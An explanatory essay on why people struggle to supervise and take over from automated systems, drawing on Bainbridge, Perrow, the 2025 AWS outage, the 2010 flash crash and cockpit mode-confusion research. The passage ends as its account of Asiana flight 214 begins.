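# Human intervention when automated systems fail, and the limits of human attention

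## What automation leaves for people to do

Automation means a machine or program doing work that a person did or could do. Autopilots hold aircraft on course, control systems run chemical plants, and software approves payments. Most of the time these processes run without human help, but an operator is still responsible for watching each one, correcting it and taking over when the automation fails. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined that job since the 1940s, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Many have concluded that better machines can make the operator's job harder.

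In 1985 a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pushed the nose towards the dead engine. The autopilot steered against the push, correcting a little more each moment, until it reached its limit. Then it sounded an alert and switched itself off, and the aircraft fell into a steep spiral dive. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), by Barry Strauch, who worked on the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, reports that the forces of the dive dragged the landing gear out of its housing. The gear slowed the aircraft, which gave the pilots time to understand what was happening, and they landed safely in San Francisco. Investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor his instruments, and suggested that flying by hand from the moment the engine failed would probably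 have prevented the accident. But the pilots had been watching the autopilot fly for hours, and its corrections had hidden the plainest sign of trouble, an aircraft drifting off course.

### Supervisory control and degrees of automation

The pilots were exercising supervisory control, which means setting goals for a machine, watching it and intervening, without steering it continuously. Much of the idea came from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could direct partly autonomous underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. A supervisor plans, programs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses faults, intervenes and learns from the result. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found such jobs in nuclear plants, ships, urban railways and the monitoring of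 hospital patients. A single decision can have very serious consequences, and to make it well the supervisor must absorb a lot of information quickly and draw complicated inferences from it.

Automation also comes in degrees. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In between, the computer may suggest an action, carry out one that the person approves, or act unless the person objects in time. Because a single scale doesn't show which part of the work the machine does, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A car that warns of an obstacle gathers and analyses information, but leaves the driver to choose an action and carry it out. Automatic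 emergency braking performs all four functions, but only for one narrow kind of event.

Designers who use this model decide separately how far to automate each function. They judge each choice mainly by its effects on the person: mental workload, complacency, loss of skill, and situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next). The machine's reliability and the risks of its decisions are secondary criteria. This ranking makes sense if automation, as Parasuraman and his co-authors put it, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

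The model is better at describing designs than at predicting behaviour. In a reply to comments by the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, because the outcome probably depends on more than how a person processes information. The four functions are still useful for stating exactly what a machine has taken over and what is left for people to do.

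### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), whose title Strauch borrowed, is the standard account of the work that automation leaves for people. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process industries such as chemicals and power. She uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. Some of her premises follow from how designers divide the work, and would hold even for an operator who never tired or forgot anything. The rest concern human attention, memory and skill, so experiments can provide evidence against them.

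A designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient automates as much as possible. This does not remove human error from the system, because designers make errors too. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be what Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Nobody chose them to suit a person or to fit together. They amount to monitoring, which is checking that the automatic system works, and takeover, which is taking control when it does not.

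Automation handles the routine cases, which an average operator could have managed. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, and the usual actions may not control it. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Bainbridge concludes that a person monitoring automated decisions has "an impossible task". If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person, weighing more variables and applying more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no clear standard for rejecting one.

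That argument is a little too strong, because people can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. An operator who could never calculate the best valve settings can still see that a tank is about to overflow. The argument holds fully only where a bad decision looks like a good one until it is too late to reverse. Bainbridge herself mentioned that designers could make the computer's decisions easier to check by having it use methods, and work at a speed, that the operator can follow, even when another method would be more efficient. The company would then lose some of the efficiency it bought the computer to gain.

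Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, she argued that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down a number without taking it in.

Physical skills fade with disuse, especially the feel for how much to adjust a control and when. Studies of process operators had shown that experienced operators moved a plant to a new output level smoothly, with very few actions, while beginners made the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may be a beginner again after a long period of monitoring. He may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy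 correction.

Operators also lose their knowledge of the process, since people recall best what they use often and acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the effect. Even an operator who has kept all of this knowledge needs time to learn what the process is doing now. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once has to act on minimal information.

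Bainbridge also thought the job was bad for morale because it was both very boring and very responsible. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

In 1983, she had stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others. Experiments had shown that people's ability to keep watch is limited, and several studies supported the contrast between experienced and new operators. The remark about early arrivals was an observation from control rooms. She was making a forecast when she warned that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

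Practice, better displays or shorter watches might reduce the human limitations, which are empirical. Operators would still be left with the hardest cases, and they would still have no standard for judging decisions that exceed human judgement. Those problems are logical and need a different design. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. A failure that develops within seconds requires a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that they should not build the process.

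### The ironies four decades on

Strauch compared Bainbridge's paper with later accidents and concluded that the ironies it described were unresolved and would probably remain so. He reasoned that no developer can guarantee a system free of anomalies, so regulators, companies and the public will keep demanding a human operator, who will face the same predicament.

One of his cases closely matches her predictions. On a cruise ship carrying 4,454 people, the second mate took over the watch without knowing that two senior officers had entered unsuitable settings into the automatic navigation system. The ship began to make wider and wider turns. He disengaged the automation and steered by hand, as operators learn to do in unfamiliar situations, but his corrections produced growing swings until the ship heeled to 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 people.

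The problem has persisted even in aviation, where airlines and regulators around the world read the accident reports. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airliners crashed or ran off the runway because their pilots did not monitor the airspeed, which they trusted the automation to control.

Yet Strauch also reports that accidents became rarer. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. As of 2017, the last fatal commercial jet accident there had been in 2013. He credits more reliable hardware and software, along with better procedures, oversight and training. The two findings are compatible because Bainbridge argued that it is hard to intervene once automation fails, and did not estimate how often it fails. Strauch's cases are also all accidents. They show that the mechanisms she described operate in cockpits and on ships' bridges,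 but they cannot show what share of takeovers go wrong, because pilots who take over successfully seldom appear in accident reports.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object to this tradition of learning from what went wrong. They argue that engineers treat variation in how people work as a defect to remove by training, procedures, design or automation, when it is "an indispensable asset". Work as designers imagine it always differs from work as people do it, and people close the gap by adjusting. In operating theatres, for example, technicians using new monitoring equipment to follow rapid changes in blood pressure during heart bypass had to plug in cables, label channels, zero the sensors and assemble a particular screen before each operation. The staff came to call this manually assembled screen the "normal" screen.

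Hollnagel and Dekker extend Bainbridge's account of the leftover job, which described tasks that designers knew about and could not automate. They discuss an assumption she did not address explicitly, the substitution principle, which holds that a machine can replace a person at one task and leave everything else as it was. The principle works only when the parts of a system do not interact. Where they do, the person replaced may also have been making small adjustments that nobody listed as tasks, and the organisation may discover these adjustments only when they stop.

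Hollnagel and Dekker support their case with argument and examples, but they don't measure how often variation helps or harms. The second mate's steering was also an example of human variability. They accept that people must keep variability "within acceptable limits", but it is not obvious how an organisation would tell useful adjustments from dangerous ones beforehand.

### Attention when few people remain

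A whole organisation can divide its work as the cockpit does, with machines handling routine work and a small staff handling the exceptions. The staff's attention then becomes scarce. Herbert Simon explained this kind of shortage in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

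*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces an example from Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. A foreign office's teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news, so it replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently no one asked whether the people reading the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could deal with so many more. Simon held that a new computer or department saves attention for everyone else only if it absorbs more information than it produces, a test quoted in *Economics of Information Overload* (Conversable Economist, 2015).

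An automated process that usually passes that test can fail it on a bad day. Suppose software handles 10,000 orders a day and refers one in a thousand to an employee, who needs ten minutes for each. One person can fit those 100 minutes of work in among other duties. Then a supplier changes the format of its data, and the software starts referring one order in twenty. The 500 referrals need more than 83 hours of attention, a full day's work for over ten people, but the company has only one person to handle them. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the cases may also be harder than usual.

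Karl Deutsch, a professor of government at Harvard who answered Simon in the same session, pointed out that attention is a series of operations: noticing what does not fit, tracking it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. This takes memory as well as focus. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch wanted some redundancy in organisations, so that a single bottleneck could not cut off important information. A company whose machines usually work has a strong incentive to save money by cutting that redundancy, since the second person who understands the process has nothing to do for most of the year. The same budget has to cover training, and Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training the people who do.

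## Why automated processes depend on other systems behaving predictably

If a supplier changes the format of its data, it can overwhelm a company's staff with referrals even though nothing in the company's own software has broken. The software still follows the rules its designers wrote for the old format, and they probably never documented that they were relying on it.

Even a simple rule depends on assumptions about other systems. Suppose a program orders more stock whenever fewer than 100 units remain in a warehouse. The rule works if the count is right, if deliveries arrive before the last units sell, and if nobody else is ordering the same goods. If the sales office then installs a program with the same rule, both programs will place an order when the count drops to 99, and the warehouse will receive twice what it needs. An engineer who tested either program alone would find no fault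 in it.

Assumptions about timing are especially easy to miss. Slides from a 2023 conference of USENIX, an association of computing professionals, describe servers that install software upgrades automatically, often at close to the same time, without central coordination or any alert to the operators. A company that keeps spare servers assumes they will not all fail together, but a bad upgrade can break every one within minutes. This is a common-mode failure, in which several components or backups fail from one shared cause. The slides cite an outage at the software company Datadog in March 2023. In the UK's air traffic failure later that year, a single flight plan stopped the main computer and then its backup.

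Unpredictability makes manual control harder as well as automatic control. Bainbridge wrote that the problems of both are "a function of the predictability of process behaviour". But a human driver can usually improvise at a junction where the traffic signals have gone dark, while robotaxis have stalled at such junctions.

### Perrow's two conditions

The double order of stock is only a nuisance, because someone can cancel one delivery the next morning. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of when unplanned interactions turn into disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he named two conditions. The first is complex interaction, which means that components can affect one another outside the normal production sequence, in ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. The second is tight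 coupling, which means that there is no slack between components, so a change in one quickly changes the rest. When both conditions hold, a small fault can have effects that nobody recognises and that spread before anyone has worked out what to do.

Perrow thought no organisation could meet the demands of tight coupling and complex interaction at once. Tight coupling requires central authority and strict obedience to procedures because there is no time to improvise, but people on the spot must be free to depart from those procedures when complex interaction creates a situation nobody planned for.

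Perrow did not think extra safety devices would solve the problem, since each one adds components that can interact and may encourage people to take more risks. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, and that nobody should build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from a US health agency, uses the milder phrase "almost inevitable", but also reports his view that a major accident becomes more likely over time regardless of safety measures.

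A group at Berkeley replied with examples of organisations that seemed to defy the theory. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) described US air traffic control, flight operations on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity grid that included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three ran hazardous technology that the researchers considered complex and tightly coupled, yet were far more reliable than organisation theory would predict. The researchers credited agreement on safety goals, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and the redundancy that Perrow distrusted.

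*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) rejects both positions. Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley researchers, had defined a highly reliable organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. The paper points out that almost any surviving organisation would pass this test, and argues for comparing accident rates instead. By that measure, carrier landings are fairly dangerous.

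They also deny that the Berkeley examples meet Perrow's conditions. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the airspace into sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is hard to reconcile with a system full of unforeseen interactions. The space shuttle is a better example of such a system. At any time it had more than 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with problems that engineers had not completely resolved.

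The examples therefore don't refute Perrow, but this reasoning could become circular. If critics can reclassify every safe organisation as loosely coupled, no safety record could ever count against the theory. A fair test would measure coupling beforehand, for instance by how many minutes an operator has before a fault spreads. The word "inevitable" also makes the theory harder to test, because it sets no date by which the accident must happen.

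Dulac and his co-authors object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when many others add no complexity. Engineers can replace a hazardous material, put slack between components, or fit connectors that won't accept the wrong cable. They can also limit the damage without foreseeing the cause, as shipbuilders do with lifeboats. Accidents are then not inevitable, and the risk depends on how much efficiency designers choose to give up for slack. That seems the most defensible version of Perrow's theory, and it is also the most useful for understanding software failures, because software designers choose most of the coupling themselves.

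### The AWS failure of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, much of its Northern Virginia region failed, starting with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. When the DNS record is empty, programs cannot make new connections to the database, even if it is working normally.

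AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the record came to be empty. Services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and software keeps them up to date as machines join, fail or fill up. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They work independently in separate groups of data centres, so the others can carry on if one fails.

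That night one Enactor correctly confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force, but was then unusually slow to apply it. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest one everywhere. The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Just then the second Enactor was starting its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan that was now in use, and every address for the database disappeared. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply any more plans, so people had to repair it by hand.

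Each program had followed its rule. Checking a plan's age only once, at the start, is safe only if the Enactor finishes before the result goes out of date. AWS does not say what delayed the first Enactor. The failure also required two Enactors, so the copies AWS had installed for resilience made it possible, much as Perrow would have expected. But his critics could answer that a program can check the plan's age again when it writes the plan, which requires no additional copy of the program.

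The empty record was only the beginning of the trouble. These are the main events in Pacific time:

| Event | Time | Since the start |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's record becomes empty | 11:48 PM | – |
| Engineers identify DNS as the source | 12:38 AM | 50 min |
| Engineers restore all DNS information | 2:25 AM | 2 h 37 min |
| All physical servers have leases again | 5:28 AM | 5 h 40 min |
| New servers receive network settings at normal speed | 10:36 AM | 10 h 48 min |
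| Server launches return fully to normal | 1:50 PM | 14 h 2 min |
| Engineers switch automatic failover back on | 2:09 PM | 14 h 21 min |
| AWS's stated end of the event | 2:20 PM | 14 h 32 min |

Engineers took 50 minutes to find the first fault and another hour and 47 minutes to correct it. The outage had disabled some of their tools, which they had to repair as they worked. They took almost 12 more hours to clear up most of the consequences.

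Much of that work concerned EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management programs hold a lease on each physical server and must check in with it every few minutes, using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases slowly expired. Customers' existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the management programs tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. So many renewals were needed that they timed out before the programs could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

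AWS gives no figures for this queue, but an invented example shows why waiting would not have helped. Suppose a program can renew ten leases a second and drops any request older than five minutes. It can handle 3,000 requests in that time, so it would clear a queue of 2,000. If 30,000 are waiting, most expire in the queue and return as new requests, which keeps the program overloaded even though the original fault has gone. The program may also spend its time on renewals that will expire before it finishes.

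This situation had "no established operational recovery procedure", and the engineers worked carefully to avoid making it worse. They first tried several measures that AWS does not describe. At 4:14 AM they began restricting incoming work and restarting selected management machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease.

The recovery then caused the next failure. The system that sends network settings to new servers had its own backlog, so new servers started up before they could communicate properly. A separate program that tested whether machines were healthy put these servers into service, removed them when they failed its tests, and brought them back when they passed a later one. The switching overloaded the testing program, and the resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which takes a whole group of data centres out of use for a service. This left some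 customers' applications without enough machines to carry their traffic, although many of the removed machines were working.

Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped. A failed health test normally means a broken machine, and the failover rule depended on that. Unlike the rule, the engineers could take into account that the network settings were late. They accepted a risk, because a real failure during the next four and a half hours would not have triggered the usual protection.

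Other services had similar hidden dependencies. Redshift, a data-analysis service, normally repairs itself by replacing servers, but could not because EC2 was not launching any. AWS staff did not finish restoring the affected clusters until 4:05 AM on 21 October. The website where customers report problems moved to another region as designed. It was also designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid answers instead, and the website locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 AM.

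### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading produced a much faster failure on US markets on May 6, 2010. Staff at two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). News of the European debt crisis had already unsettled traders that day. By 2:30 PM Eastern time, buyers' standing orders for the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55 per cent.

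Two minutes later, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

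The rule worked only if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and keep only small holdings. They soon began to sell, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. In a simplified calculation, if every contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, it adds *k* contracts to the volume, and the program sells another 0.09*k* contracts in the next minute. Once *k* is above about 11, each round of selling is larger than the last, until something else intervenes or the program runs out of contracts.

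*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines transactions from more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the previous three days. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 PM on the day of the crash, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, and the price fell 1.7 per cent in roughly the same time. The 16 most active high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a fund's sale of 75,000 contracts. The relation between their holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the days before, so their programs did not malfunction or even behave unusually. The study does not settle what caused the crash, because prices and holdings influence each other. It also reports a dispute over the fund's role. The data company Nanex argued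 that the fund never submitted orders that would trade immediately, while other researchers found that half of its sell orders were of a type that does.

At 2:45:28 PM the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no order could execute. Trading resumed with an auction like the one that opens each day. Selling pressure had eased, more buyers had appeared, and prices soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 PM. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. The company had an interest in saying so, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause, but the timing and the sequence of orders make its account plausible.

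Pauses helped less in the trading of individual shares. Many firms had set their own programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether their systems could handle the volume, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Others withdrew entirely. Each decision was prudent for the firm, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers while the market stayed open. Orders to sell at any price were matched with token offers to buy at a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

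The exchange's five-second pause applied to everyone trading the E-Mini, so it stopped the programs from reacting to one another's trades, whereas a firm that paused on its own left the rest trading. Five seconds is too short for people to investigate anything. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee that advised the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. AWS's engineers also got their system working again by making it do less for a while. After the outage, AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove during failover.

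### How often people have to step in

Two famous failures cannot show how often automation needs human intervention, so Courtney Nash studied a larger sample in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024). Nash runs the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public reports of software incidents. She searched it for terms such as "automated", "load balancing" and "self-healing", which produced 459 reports, and narrowed these to 189. She then coded whether automation in each incident detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with the solution, and whether people had to intervene.

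Automation often had several of these roles, sometimes competing ones. In the AWS failure a year later, it had most of them. Software created the empty record, other software detected the failing health tests, and the failover made matters worse. People had to intervene to resolve 75 per cent of the incidents Nash studied.

That figure covers only publicly reported incidents, so it does not measure the share of all faults that automation cannot handle. Companies choose which incidents to write up publicly, and their reports leave out much of what happened internally. Her search could also find only reports that mentioned automation in the expected words. Most importantly, a fault that software repairs within a second rarely becomes an incident. Suppose software repairs 9,900 of 10,000 faults without anyone noticing. If the other 100 all lead to public reports and people step in for 75 of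 them, a study of the reports will find human intervention in 75 per cent of cases, even though people stepped in for less than 1 per cent of all faults. Nash's result is good evidence that people remain essential once an automated system has failed badly enough to make news, but it is not evidence for or against automating less.

The faults that automation repairs unnoticed are a serious argument in its favour. AWS says its DNS automation can recover from a wide variety of problems, and staff could hardly maintain hundreds of thousands of changing records by hand. Similarly, SEC staff (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types of it may make periods of stress worse. Outsiders cannot say how large the benefit is without counts of the faults that software repaired unaided. But AWS fairly clearly still considers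 its automation worthwhile. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide after the outage, but intended to switch them on again once engineers had fixed the timing fault and added protection against incorrect plans.

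## Automation surprises: when operators misread what the machine is doing

AWS's engineers needed 50 minutes to trace their outage to DNS, but pilots may have only seconds to work out why an aircraft is not doing what they expected. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, take the term from a handbook chapter they had written with Charles Billings a year earlier. Nothing has to be broken for the automation's settings to make it do something different from what the crew believes it will do. Crews mostly discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, such as a climb that continues past the altitude where it should have stopped, and seldom from the displays that show the state of the automation, so they may have little time left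 to recover.

Earl Wiener, who studied automated cockpits for NASA, summed up pilots' difficulty in three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? A display can show what the automation is doing, but pilots have to know the automation's rules to explain why. To predict what it will do next, they must also foresee which events will trigger those rules.

### Modes that change by themselves

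A mode is a machine state that determines how the machine responds to an input. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one, like typing a password with caps lock on. On one type of airliner, pilots used the same display to set either an angle of descent or a vertical speed, and 2.5 degrees looked much like 2,500 feet a minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who intends that angle but is in vertical speed mode will descend about four times as fast.

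In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) tested whether airline pilots would catch this mistake in a simulator. The pilots flew their approaches in the angle mode, but on one approach an experimenter triggered the vertical speed mode instead. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path.

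Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. An autopilot can also change mode on its own, when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep it from flying too slowly. A pilot who has pressed all the right buttons can therefore still be wrong about the mode. According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the operator does not fully understand how it works, and the feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak.

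### Altitude capture as two state machines

All three conditions were present in a case that NASA researchers observed when 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. An MD-88 captain climbing to 5,000 feet had entered that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function to level the aircraft off there. As the aircraft came near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that flies a smooth curve into level flight, and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb. A few seconds earlier, this would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed towards 5,000 feet. In the new mode, it cancelled the levelling-off and left no limit on the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft passed the altitude, and it levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His explanation was wrong,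 because the function had armed and then disarmed itself.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) uses this case to show how a computer can search for surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. Rushby describes both the autopilot and the pilot's understanding of it as state machines, which list the states something can be in and the rules for how each event moves it from one state to another.

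The autopilot has two variables, its mode and whether the capture function is armed. When the aircraft nears the selected altitude with the function armed, the mode becomes "altitude capture" and the function disarms. When the pilot selects vertical speed, the mode becomes "vertical speed" and nothing else changes. The pilot's model has only one variable, whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. In this model, arming the function makes this true, and it stays true until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot disarms the function.

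The real autopilot will level off if the capture function is armed or if the mode is already altitude capture. The two machines agree as long as that condition is true exactly when the pilot expects the aircraft to level off. Running both on the same events shows where they part:

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture function | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
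| Start of climb | Vertical speed | Off | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears altitude | Altitude capture | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | **No** | **Yes** |

Rushby's program tries the possible events in every order and checks for agreement after each event, a technique called model checking. It found this sequence in 0.24 seconds. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real crews, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

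Rushby also used the program to test repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had analysed the same case by hand, proposed keeping the capture function armed until the aircraft was holding its new altitude. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new surprise, in which a pilot who pressed "altitude hold" partway up would unknowingly disarm the function. He corrected this, and the program found another. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during the levelling-off would expect to cancel the manoeuvre, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Once Rushby had made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, the machines matched in all seven states they could reach.

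He then added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture function could change at any moment, and the disagreements returned. They stopped causing trouble when he added a light showing whether the function was armed and assumed the pilot checked it before every action.

Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real MD-88, and the mental model he gave the pilot is a plausible guess based on how such systems seem to work. A disagreement between the model and the rules is therefore good evidence that a design could mislead a reasonable person, but finding none clears the design only for the model he tested. The method also leaves out attention, so experiments are needed to find out whether pilots really check an indicator before every action.

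### What pilots know and where they look

Woods and Sarter drew on their own simulator studies of airline pilots. In one experiment, 20 pilots flew an hour-long route from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the type in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Most had no difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route.

The 20 pilots did worse in unusual situations. Before take-off, an instructor asked how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling back the throttles, reversing the thrust and braking. But at that speed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, would have pushed the throttles forward again unless they disconnected it. Three of the 16 realised this when the instructor asked about it directly, so they had the knowledge but had not used it. Fourteen pilots suggested at least one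 way of leaving the automatic approach mode that would not have worked, which could delay them by vital seconds if they had to avoid another aircraft.

Late in the flight the experimenters switched off the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway. People are bad at noticing when something disappears, and some pilots took several minutes to notice that the guidance symbols had vanished from the display they were looking at. In the MD-88, too, the only warning that the capture function had disarmed was a small window going blank.

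In many of these tests, pilots only answered questions, and a pilot who forgets the autothrottle when answering might remember it when the throttles move under his hand. The results are therefore better evidence of gaps in pilots' knowledge than of how often they would make mistakes in a real emergency.

To find out where pilots look, Sarter worked with Randy Mumaw of Boeing, Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois and researchers at NASA. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now*, describes how twenty pilots from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded their eye movements. During the flight, the experimenters made the display show false modes to see whether the pilots would notice.

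The pilots looked at basic readings such as airspeed and altitude far more than at the mode indications. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves or to notice changes the automation had made. Sometimes they looked at an indication without working out what it meant for the aircraft. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* adds that operators can be aware of information they never looked at directly, so eye movements alone cannot measure how much a pilot knows.

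It makes sense for pilots to watch airspeed and altitude most closely, because an error in either can kill everyone on board. This habit also explains why crews discover surprises late, since a wrong mode changes those readings only after the aircraft has begun to respond. Unlike the pilot in Rushby's model, these pilots did not check the light before every action.

Surprises in ordinary service are fairly common and usually harmless. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year, or roughly one in every hundred flights, given a median of 28 flights a month. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, report from the same survey that 90 per cent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage. They estimate that each pilot has a surprise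 serious enough to report about once every three years.

De Boer and Dekker also used the survey to compare the theory that surprises come from excessive trust and poor attention with the theory that they come from the difficulty of making sense of a complex system. They favour the second theory, partly because 89 per cent of the pilots said they had discovered the surprise themselves, without being alerted by an alarm or a colleague. But the survey leaves out any surprises the pilots never knew about.

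The answers about causes are also hard to interpret. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63 per cent of the events. De Boer and Dekker reason that certified aircraft systems rarely malfunction, so they count these answers as signs that the pilots did not understand the system. They are probably right in many cases, but they did not inspect the aircraft, and their reinterpretation turns the most common answer into support for their preferred theory.

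### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), explains how the crew lost automatic control of airspeed without noticing.

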